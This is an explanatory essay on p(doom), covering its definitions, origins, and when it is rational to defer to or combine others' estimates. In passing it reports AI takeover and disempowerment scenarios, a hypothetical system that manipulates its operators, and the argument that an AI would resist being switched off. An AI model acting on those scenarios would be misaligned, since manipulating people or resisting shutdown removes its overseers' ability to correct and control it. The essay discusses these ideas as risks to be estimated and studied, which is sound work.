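# Deferring to others on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI: the case of p(doom)

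## What is p(doom), and what does it mean to defer to someone's estimate?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People who work on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, use the term to compare how worried they are, and since 2023 journalists and company executives have used it too. Estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his above 99%.

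Nobody can look up the true value of p(doom), and a reader who doesn't have years to study the question will be tempted to adopt the estimate of someone who has studied it that long. Philosophers call this deference, which means letting another person's estimate change or replace one's own because it is theirs, without having assessed their reasons.

### A degree of belief about a particular event

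A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It is not a frequency, since we have no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a spectator's belief that one team has a 20% chance of winning a match. The spectator can hold this belief even if the teams have never played each other, and it shows in the bets the spectator would accept. The explainer concedes that people's numbers may drift with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. That is a fair warning against reading the figures as measurements, but it doesn't imply that all guesses are equally good, either about AI or about the match.

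Odds express a credence as the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 15% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. Both outcomes count as existential catastrophes, so her p(doom) is 20% and her odds are 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 1 to 4. She then learns something that is twice as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds double to 2 to 4, and her p(doom) rises to about 33%. The same discovery would take someone who began at 1% only to about 2%. Statisticians call the factor of two a likelihood ratio. Odds are convenient because the discovery multiplies them by the same factor wherever a person starts.

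The 15% counts as "doom" because the definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, later defined existential risks more simply as those that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential"; Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes both definitions. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a disaster is existential. Bostrom described even the worst disasters people have lived through as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not settle the long-term fate of the species. A listener who takes the "20%" from the researcher above as her estimate of extinction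 would overstate that estimate by a factor of four.

Numbers still have an advantage over words. *What is "p(doom)"?* observes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. Two people could therefore agree that they are optimistic without noticing how far apart their estimates are.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term appears to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. Tyler used it again in a 2010 comment about deference, which readers voted down. He argued that anyone interested in p(doom) would do badly to consult an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. He reasoned that the people with the highest estimates start such organisations, which then have a motive to promote a high figure because donors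 give in proportion to how large they think the risk is. His target was the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The next known use of the term seems to be in a series of written discussions about AI risk that MIRI hosted in late 2021. On 6 November, Rohin Shah, a researcher more hopeful than most of the other participants, was questioning MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had sketched a scenario in which a system trained on games, text and puzzles begins to manipulate the people around it. Shah answered that he could see how this would lead to existential catastrophe if the programmers were not worried by the early warning sign, and added that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that a disagreement about the overall probability might depend on it. MIRI published the log the following March as *Shah and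 Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky 2022). Shah did not explain the phrase and Yudkowsky did not ask about it, so it may already have been in private use. It is unknown whether the term reached Shah from Tyler or Shah coined it independently.

The term came into wide use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio issued public warnings. That July, *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), from Australia's ABC News, reported that AI experts had been asking each other "What's your p(doom)?" It defined the term as a best guess at the likelihood that AI "ultimately turns on humanity", which is a somewhat different event from Bostrom's. By September 2026 the figures had set off a public dispute, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered.

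### Deferring and being persuaded

The vocabulary of deference is easier to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a ten-year-old car. After driving it and listening to the engine, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the gearbox will fail within a year. That 10% is her independent impression, meaning what she believes based on her own assessment of the reasons, leaving out what anyone else believes. A mechanic then inspects the car and puts the chance at 60%, without explaining why.

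She may decide that he knows gearboxes and she does not, and replace her own figure with his 60%, which is adopting an estimate outright. Or she may suspect that mechanics are gloomy about old cars and settle on 40%, which is only moving towards his estimate. She has deferred in both cases, and the number she ends with is her all-things-considered estimate, meaning what she believes after also taking his opinion into account. A person's all-things-considered estimate can differ widely from their own impression. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in June 2024 that his own impression of the risk from AI was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account.

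Suppose instead that the mechanic shows her metal filings in the gearbox oil. She knows what filings mean and raises her estimate to 50% because of them. This is persuasion, and it changes her independent impression. She would have raised it as much if the seller's teenage son had shown her the same oil. A reply in the comments on Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same distinction. A person's independent impression can include other people's arguments, to the extent that the person finds them convincing.

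In practice, it is hard to separate weighing someone's reasons from trusting the person who gives them. Another commenter on the post warned that people often believe they are weighing technical reasons when they are using those reasons as an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker also chooses which reasons to give, and may have left out the counterarguments. Our buyer, for example, may not know how many filings a healthy gearbox sheds, in which case much of what felt like evidence was the mechanic's confidence.

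Adopting an estimate differs from moving towards it in other ways. A second buyer, who had put the chance of failure at 90%, would become less worried by adopting the mechanic's 60%, although the mechanic thinks the gearbox will probably fail. Learning that an expert shares one's fear can therefore be a good reason to fear less. A person who discards their own model of the gearbox and keeps only the mechanic's 60% may well be more accurate than before, but they no longer know how to adjust that estimate when they learn that the seller changed the oil last week. The commenter who raised this problem called it deferring "destructively" and recommended keeping one's own estimate separate from the expert's, while admitting that the two tend to blend over time.

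The reverse of deference, which one commenter called anti-deference, is moving away from a view because of who holds it. If nobody in AI safety takes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously, his doubts about current methods might make people in the field expect advanced AI sooner than they otherwise would. Like people who defer, they would be reacting to the person rather than the argument, and this can be just as conformist.

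### Clarke's suspicion

Clarke wrote about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who gives a "median" of 2040 thinks advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Clarke noticed that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer, but he seldom heard anyone say how they had reached theirs. He suspected that only a small fraction had formed an independent impression. If so, people were probably treating one another's views as independent when everything the community knew about timelines came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

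The car buyer can make the same mistake. She asks three friends about the gearbox, and when each says 60%, she starts to feel sure. But all three got their answer from the same mechanic, so she has heard only one independent opinion.

Clarke feared that this would make people overconfident, or "too resilient", meaning that they would hold their estimates too firmly against new evidence because they believed they already had more evidence than they did. The community might come to think it had mostly settled the question of timelines because the same views kept being repeated. He also expected odd subgroups to form, in which the people who talked to each other most would converge on similar dates for no good reason. He allowed in a footnote that this is not always bad, since it is useful to have different groups doing serious work on different assumptions. He also worried that people would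 defer in faulty ways, since deferring is difficult and people who never discuss how they do it never have to check whether their method makes sense. As a remedy, he suggested that people say whom they are deferring to and how, and he gave some example phrases.

Clarke presented all this as a suspicion. He had no figures, so he attached a short survey to the post to get some. An anecdote came straight away from a commenter, who recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Asked why they thought so, they said that smart people whom they trusted were saying it. The commenter went to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. This fits Clarke's pattern, though the evidence is thin (the commenter no longer remembered what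 the threshold was). The commenter also recalled that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A borrowed opinion can be correct, but the people who repeated this one gave a listener no more reason to believe it than Hassabis alone had given.

### Why p(doom) is a harder case than timelines

Clarke mentioned in passing that discussions of p(doom) might also benefit from clearer deference. But the two cases differ in ways that make deferring about p(doom) harder.

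The event in p(doom) is less well defined than the event in a timeline forecast. Forecasters disagree about what counts as advanced AI, but they can write down a test and wait for a system to pass it. The term p(doom) leaves the period, the conditions and the outcome unclear. Isaac King (2024) noted in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years or the chance that people die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, whenever that may be. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *taboo p doom* pointed out that "doom" can suggest either that a bad outcome will happen or that it is already inevitable, and one person could reasonably give very different probabilities to the two. Someone who adopts another person's estimate of 20% without knowing what it refers to may therefore apply it to a different event.

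The other difficulty is that no one could score the forecast after an extinction. The car buyer can ask how the mechanic's earlier warnings turned out, and within a year she will know about this one. A forecast of advanced AI by 2040 can also be checked in 2040. For p(doom), survival is the only result that someone is certain to be around to record, and it is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 1%, and people are still here in 2100. The first had assigned 90% to survival and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, after a wait of more than seventy years. People who survived a lesser catastrophe could score the forecasts, though they might need a very long time to establish that the loss was permanent.

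Deference can still be reasonable. People often defer on matters they cannot check, and someone who refuses to do so here has only an independent impression, which may be worth very little. A borrowed estimate also needs to be more reliable for choosing a career or writing a law than for deciding whether to spend a weekend reading about the subject. Under what conditions, and for what purposes, is someone else's p(doom) worth adopting?

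## Do people who quote a p(doom) mean the same event?

People who quote a p(doom) often mean different events. They differ over which outcome counts, what period the estimate covers, whether they assume that advanced AI arrives, and whether they assume that governments do nothing about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a single probability of extinction can be informative when its endpoint, time horizon, deployment assumptions and evidence are clear.

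### Four answers from one set of beliefs

Suppose an economist thinks there is an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, will exist by 2100. If it does, she thinks there is a 25% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems end up governing the world and people cannot get control back. If AI takes over, she thinks there is a 40% chance that humans go extinct. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she also thinks that AI can't take over without AGI or wipe us out without taking over, and that any takeover or extinction would happen by 2100.

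If someone asks her how likely a takeover is given AGI, she answers 25%. If they ask how likely a takeover is by 2100, she has to allow for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive, so she multiplies 0.80 by 0.25 and answers 20%. Her probability of extinction given AGI is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. Her probability of extinction by 2100 is 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 8%.

Any of the four answers could be called her p(doom), and she hasn't changed her mind between them. A listener who hears 25% and takes it as the chance that AI kills everyone this century overstates her estimate threefold. Someone who hears 20% and wrongly assumes that it is conditional on AGI may multiply it by 0.80 and get 16%, which is too low because it discounts twice for the possibility that AGI never comes.

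A listener also can't infer the beliefs behind a p(doom) from the figure alone. An economist who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, will say 8%. Someone who thinks AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving by then, but an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does, will also say 8%. If a company then builds AGI, the economist's probability of extinction rises to 10% and the other person's rises to 80%. Anyone who had adopted the 8% from one of them without knowing the reasoning would not know which new figure to use.

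Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that people who mean different things by the term end up arguing about different questions. King lists four meanings and says there are "like 10 other things" it can mean, each with its own points of dispute. Whether AI will kill us within ten years may depend on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can become AGI at all. That question is irrelevant if the figure is conditional on superintelligence, and people then disagree about how hard it would be to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its builders intend. King calls the post "complete speculation" informed by many arguments on Twitter, so it is evidence that people talk past each other, but not of how often they do.

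### What counts as doom

Some writers take doom to mean that everyone dies. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction from AI. He relies on that definition when he calculates that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, or a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation would be wrong for the researcher in the previous section, whose 20% included only 5% for extinction. Lowering her total by 0.1 percentage points, in the same proportions, would save about two million lives.

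People can mean different things even by extinction. One writer on LessWrong reports meeting people who think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but who put their p(doom) near zero, because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. Another LessWrong writer distinguishes between mindless machines replacing us and conscious machines replacing us and spreading a rich culture through the universe, which he thinks is "maybe not so bad". Conscious machines might count as "Earth-originating intelligent life", the phrase Bostrom uses in his definition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes that definition but deliberately focuses on humanity instead.

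The two most different events that people mean by doom are everyone dying and everyone living under AI systems that they can't overrule. A LessWrong post urged people to taboo p(doom), which means saying what they fear without using the term. It described a future in which everyone who is born lives a very good life but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have had. This would be a disaster to a total utilitarian, who judges a future by the sum of the wellbeing in it and so counts the vast populations that never exist as a loss. Many other people would be content with it. The post also pointed out that two people could give the same p(doom) while one expects AI to take us apart for our atoms and the other expects a slow, bloodless loss of influence, and that preventing these outcomes probably requires different measures.

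*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar point about economic growth and social welfare, which can differ greatly between scenarios with the same p(doom). The expected loss from an event is its probability times the average loss if it happens, and someone who adopts another person's p(doom) gets only the probability.

Values also affect which outcomes a person counts in that first factor. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Carlsmith therefore needs a separate premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be such an event, and he grants that people can question it. Two people might agree on what AI systems will do and still give different p(doom)s because they disagree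 about how bad it would be. Anyone who defers to one of them therefore adopts a moral judgement as well as a forecast.

A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers to pick the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The options ran from mass suffering and extinction to a world in which every group becomes much better off but inequality grows. The options in between included futures in which AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever, or takes control without bloodshed while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom, although the formal definition of existential catastrophe usually includes it. One respondent who did count it said that even a gentle takeover would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

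In the same poll, the median probability given AGI was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without such loss. Someone who gave both estimates would have a p(doom) of 15% on the majority's definition and 30% on the formal one. Only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven answered the second, so the poll shows that definitions differ among people who know the subject well but is weak evidence of how common each definition is.

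A comment under King's post shows how this ambiguity can mislead someone who defers. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob thinks she means that AI will kill everyone, which he considers unlikely, so he says that his is 5%. In fact, he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. If Alice respects Bob's judgement and lowers her estimate, she will move further from his actual estimate of disempowerment.

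### Deadlines, policies and other causes

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The remark, which Harford (2026) quotes in *The problem with P(doom)*, specifies both an outcome and a deadline. Shendruk also quotes it, but restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the decade to about four years. King reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us. The period matters because a constant risk of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over ten years, just over 50% by 2100, and near certainty over a thousand years.

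People who quote a p(doom) may also differ in whether they assume that society will respond to the danger. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a p(doom) of around 80%, with most of the remaining 20% coming from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone from creating superintelligence until it is safe. When Hanania asked in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* what a non-expert should do with the forecasts, a reader replied that some of the optimistic ones surely assume that governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. If the reader is right, those forecasts are low partly because they assume regulation, so they are not an argument against it.

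Then there is the question of what causes the catastrophe. Ord's well-known estimate of one in six for this century covers every existential risk, and *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 10 of those 16.7 percentage points to AI. Anyone who quotes one in six as a p(doom) overstates his estimate for AI by about two thirds. (The paper also calls the one in six a probability of extinction, although Ord's definition of existential risk is broader.)

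Some p(doom) figures include disasters that people cause using AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", counting failures of the AI itself and harm done by people, organisations and states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him in a note to its discussion of p(doom) estimates, which it presents as estimates of extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. Amodei's event has more possible causes, and humanity might survive it and even recover.

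### Christiano's several probabilities

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, dealt with the problem in 2023 by answering several versions of the question in one post. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lays out his figures, in which "powerful AI" means AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | How he divides it |
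|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction without takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

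A person could defend citing 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's p(doom), but none of these is strictly a probability of extinction. When a reader questioned his wording, Christiano said that by "most humans" he meant more than half, and that he had been imprecise in treating the 9% as extinction. His categories also leave out some outcomes, such as one commenter's example of an immortal dictator whose rule ends after a thousand years, a future that is hardly good but not irreversible.

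Christiano's figures assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he would put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50% instead of 15%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. He also warned that he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job. He wrote that he wouldn't recommend deferring to it and "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) later listed him at 46% without specifying the event.

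Readers can't use a standard rate to convert the probability of one event into that of another, because the rate differs from person to person. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of extinction by 2050 of at least 9%. A commenter who thought those two figures were too close together gave 60% and 10%, which is a much higher p(doom) but a similar probability of extinction by 2050.

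### Can't the listener just ask?

Defenders of the term reply that most everyday language is vague and people still manage to communicate. "I'm worried about AI" is no more precise than "my p(doom) is 50%", and 50% is alarming on any of the usual definitions. Anyone who wants to know more can ask, or the speaker can briefly explain that the figure means everyone dying within a generation of superintelligence. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a way to begin a conversation. The writer would explain the basic arguments to an AI company employee who said less than 1%, and discuss what to do about the danger with one who said 80%. The writer concedes that people mean different things by the term but thinks asking "why?" will soon reveal this.

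The reply is that listeners recognise an ordinary vague remark as vague, but are liable to take "40%" as clear and never ask what it refers to. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more sharply that the main effect of p(doom) is to launder vague intuitions and fears "through a facade of quantification". Its main criticism is that the figures lack a validated method, and a better definition would not supply one.

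The defenders have the stronger argument when two people are talking, because each can ask what the other means. But people often defer to estimates from someone they can't ask. Grey and Segerie list twelve people's estimates, from 0% to 99.9%, and warn that many experts give no timeframe and that definitions of doom vary, but readers can't tell which of the twelve figures the warning applies to. Careful wording doesn't remove every ambiguity either. When the organisers of a 2026 meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", one attendee excluded futures in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, while another wondered how much control most of us have over our time even today.

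### How much of the spread could definitions explain?

The economist's answer ranges from 8% to 25% depending on the question, which changes her odds by a factor of about four. Christiano's figures range from 11% to 46%, a factor of about seven in odds. Published estimates differ by much more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) collected figures from people who were already concerned, and noted that one of them answered "a somewhat related question". Their figures ranged from 2% to over 90%, a factor of more than 400 in odds. Between LeCun's 0.01% and the 99.9% that Grey and Segerie list for Yampolskiy, the factor is about ten million. Different definitions could therefore explain much of the gap between estimates of 10% and 40%, but they are unlikely to explain the extremes, except for people like Bob. He thinks disempowerment is almost certain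 and extinction is improbable, so his answer could be at either end of the range.

Estimates vary widely even when surveys ask everyone the same question. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania reports, a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The odds at those two quartiles differ by a factor of 33. Some respondents may have interpreted the question differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

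*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of wording. One version of its question asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, another asked about human inability to control AI causing the same outcomes, and a third added a limit of 100 years. The share of respondents who gave more than 10% varied modestly with the wording, from 41.2% to 51.4%. But all three versions combined extinction with disempowerment, so the survey could not measure how much answers depend on whether "doom" includes both, which may be the largest source of confusion.

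Nobody appears to have asked a large group of the people whose p(doom)s are widely quoted for separate probabilities of takeover, extinction and disempowerment, each with the same deadline and the same assumptions about AGI and policy. Until someone does, we can only guess how much of their disagreement comes from definitions. In one forecasting tournament on existential risk, the organisers did define the event. One participant found arguing about it frustrating, but he learned that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century at all.

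## When is it rational to adopt someone else's probability?

Adopting someone else's probability is rational for a person who has good reason to adopt it whatever it turns out to be. Formal epistemology, the mathematical study of degrees of belief, makes this into a definition. Let A be some event, such as rain tomorrow. A listener treats a speaker as an expert on A if, for every number x,

C(A, given that the speaker's credence in A is x) = x

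where C is the listener's own credence just before learning the speaker's. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this the standard definition of an expert.

A man planning an outdoor wedding looks at the sky and puts the chance of rain at 30%. If he treats the local weather forecaster as an expert, he adopts whatever probability she gives, whether 70% or 5%, and sets aside his own. He has good reason to do so because she is well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and because she has seen the same sky as well as satellite images that he hasn't. Her calibration alone would not be enough. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who said 20% every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who noticed a black cloud could do better. The man should also stop relying on a good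 forecast if he sees a storm coming over the hill an hour after she made it, because he then knows something she didn't.

One can also defer to a probability that isn't a person's. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in the 1980s) sets up a general framework for probabilities about "true" probabilities. The "true" probability can be an objective chance, an expert's credence, or the credence someone would eventually reach with fuller knowledge. For p(doom), most people want to know the last of these, and they hope an expert's figure is close to it.

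The definition is a strict test of deference because it must hold "for every number". A student might say she would believe whatever a certain professor thinks about the risk from AI. She would adopt his figure if he said 10%, but if he said 95%, she would decide that his judgment was unreliable. She is using her own view to choose when to trust him, so she doesn't treat him as an expert in this sense. If she did, and she thought he was equally likely to say 10% or 50%, then before he spoke her credence should be 30%, the average of the two figures.

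### More evidence or better judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished deferring to someone because they have more evidence from deferring to someone because they assess evidence better.

Easwaran and colleagues give a clear example of one person having more evidence than another. Two people share everything they know and agree on a probability. One of them then gathers more evidence while the other learns nothing new. If the one who gathered evidence has forgotten nothing, the other should adopt whatever probability she now holds.

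In their example of better judgement, two meteorologists have exactly the same evidence, a set of complicated weather data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If one of them interprets such data perfectly and the other makes mistakes, the perfect interpreter should keep her figure and the other should adopt it.

An adviser who has all of the listener's evidence and more can simply state a probability. But an adviser who only has better judgement may lack some of that evidence, so the listener should share it before asking for her forecast. People who adopt a p(doom) from a podcast can't share their evidence with the speaker first, although few of them are likely to know anything relevant that the speaker doesn't.

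If an employee of an AI company has seen unpublished tests of an unreleased system, an outsider has good reason to adopt that employee's estimate of what the system can do. But p(doom) also depends on how governments will respond and how systems that nobody has built yet will behave. No company has test results for those questions, and the main arguments about them are public. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates differ by a factor of about ten million in odds, and it is hard to believe that either has private evidence strong enough to explain that gap. Anyone who adopts one of their figures is therefore relying mostly on that person's judgement, which is difficult to check when none of the forecasts can be scored yet.

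Someone new to the subject has a reason to defer to almost everyone in the field, because they have read more than she has. But some of them put the probability at 1% and others at 90%, and she can't adopt both.

### Combining 1% and 90%

The simplest way to combine two estimates is linear averaging, which adds them and divides by two. The average of 1% and 90% is 45.5%.

Another way to combine two probabilities is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of their product. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Their product is 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The square root of that is about 1 to 3.3, which is a probability of 23%.

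Easwaran and colleagues recommend multiplying the odds without taking a root. If the two credences are p and q, the result is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For estimates of 1% and 90%, the odds stay at 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. This rule treats an estimate of 50% as no evidence either way, so an estimate of 10% counts as evidence against the event. That would be odd if most people started out thinking the event very unlikely. One version of the rule therefore has an adjustable break-even point, the estimate that a listener would treat as no evidence either way. If two people have the same break-even point, the listener multiplies their odds and divides the result by the odds at that point.

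| The two estimates | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds | Odds multiplied, break-even at 50% | Odds multiplied, break-even at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 90% | 45.5% | 23% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% and 15% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 2% | 15% |

When two estimates are close together, their linear average and the geometric mean of their odds hardly differ, and a listener can use either. When the estimates are 1% and 90%, the linear average is 45.5%, about twice the geometric mean of 23%. Replacing the 1% with LeCun's 0.01% barely changes the linear average, which falls to 45%, but the geometric mean falls to 3%. Few people can tell by introspection whether their credence is 1% or 0.01%, so the geometric mean's sensitivity to that difference is a weakness. Linear averaging has the opposite weakness, since its result hardly changes when the lower estimate falls a hundredfold.

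Each rule is right in some situations. Linear averaging suits a listener who thinks one of the two forecasters has the correct probability but has no idea which. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether an urn of 100 balls will contain 1 red ball or 90. The chance of drawing a red ball is then 45.5%, and anyone who offered bets as if it were 23% would lose money over time. A listener is in a similar situation if they think AI will turn out to be either easy or very hard to control, and that each forecaster is right about one of these possibilities.

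The geometric mean of their odds makes more sense if both people are interpreting the same evidence and both make errors. If each is as likely to overstate the odds by some factor as to understate them by that factor, the best guess is the geometric mean, which is above the lower estimate by the same factor as it is below the higher one.

Multiplying the odds suits people who have separate evidence. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that she has calculated the right dose of a drug. She asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and he is 96% confident in the same dose. Either kind of average would lower her confidence slightly, even though he has confirmed her answer. Multiplying the odds raises it to 99.9%, because two doctors working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Updating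 on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the rule as, in effect, adding the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances. It also shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

The rule also has a practical advantage, which is that multiplying gives the same answer in any order. With repeated averaging, the order matters. A person at 30% who averages with someone at 50%, and then averages the result with someone at 80%, ends at 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 52.5%. Someone who forms a p(doom) by averaging in each new interview she hears will therefore give the most weight to the latest guest.

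A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggested an experiment in which participants give their own probability for a claim about AI, see someone else's, and then give a new one. The experimenter would compare the change with the one multiplication would give. This could show, for example, whether people defer more to professors than to laypeople. But multiplication is the rational ideal only if the other person's evidence is separate from the participant's and the break-even point is right, and neither is easy to establish for p(doom).

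The break-even point alone can determine the answer. Suppose two researchers both started at 1%, studied different evidence, and each arrived at 10%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. Someone who also started at 1% should multiply her odds by 11 twice, which takes her to 55%, far above either of them. If she and both researchers had started at 50% instead, the same two reports of 10% should take her to about 1%. A listener who hears only "10%" can't tell whether the speaker's evidence made them more worried or less. In the extreme case, a listener who gives 1% herself also sets the break-even point for a speaker at 1%. If the speaker says 90%, she moves to 90% under the rule, so she is treating the speaker as an expert.

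The researchers in this example studied different evidence, whereas people who publish a p(doom) have often read the same arguments. Easwaran and colleagues handle partial overlap by giving each person less weight. If two people have already merged their opinions, each gets a weight of one half. Multiplying the odds with those weights gives their geometric mean, so the choice between multiplying at full weight and taking the geometric mean depends partly on how much of the evidence is shared.

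Weights don't solve the whole problem. Suppose two meteorologists are each sure that their shared data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% confident that it is 60%. Each then gives rain 55%. When they learn that they agree, they should become 90% confident that the data support the higher figure, which raises their probability of rain to 58%. Agreement from more meteorologists could bring it close to 60% but never above, since nobody thinks the data support more than that. Ten meteorologists who instead multiplied their odds of rain would reach 88%. In the same way, if ten people who have read the same papers all give a p(doom) of 55%, a listener learns something about what the papers support, but she shouldn't conclude that doom is nearly certain.

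### How much should one's own view count?

Suppose a newcomer has spent three months reading about AI risk and finds the arguments persuasive. Her independent impression is that p(doom) is 60%. She knows that nine people whose judgement she respects have read the same arguments and all estimate 10%.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues that she should give her own view no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well placed to judge. If she regards the nine as peers and averages all ten probabilities, she gets 15%. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 13%.

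Lewis's argument starts with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have discussed every consideration, and he is still at 80% while she is at 40%. An outsider, Oliver, knows nothing about trees but knows that they are equally good judges. He should say 60%, and if they had the same argument about ten thousand trees, this policy would give him a smaller error on average than favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know that they are peers too, so they should do what Oliver does. It makes no difference to the tree which of the two brains Adam happens to have. (Lewis admits in a footnote that simple averaging isn't quite the right rule, but expects a better one to give similar results.)

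Lewis argues that the newcomer's 60% already includes the arguments she finds convincing, so averaging the ten figures doesn't throw away what may seem to be her best evidence. If she then raises the average because the arguments are persuasive, she counts them twice. He also warns against supposing that experts have missed an obvious point. A first course in economics seems to contain a decisive argument against the minimum wage, yet economists, who all took that course, are divided about it. If the newcomer is worried because an AI system would resist being switched off in order to achieve its goals, the other nine people have probably heard that argument and may know an answer that she doesn't.

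She may not even be a peer. Lewis compares consulting one's own opinion alongside an expert's to consulting a sundial alongside an atomic clock. On this view, she should give her own estimate almost no weight after three months of reading, and her probability should be about 10%.

But this depends on the nine people agreeing, and experts on AI risk don't agree. Where experts are divided, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. A modest newcomer therefore can't get a precise p(doom) from the field as a whole. She can conclude that her estimate shouldn't be near 0% or 100%, and that finding the pessimists more convincing after three months is a poor reason to adopt their view.

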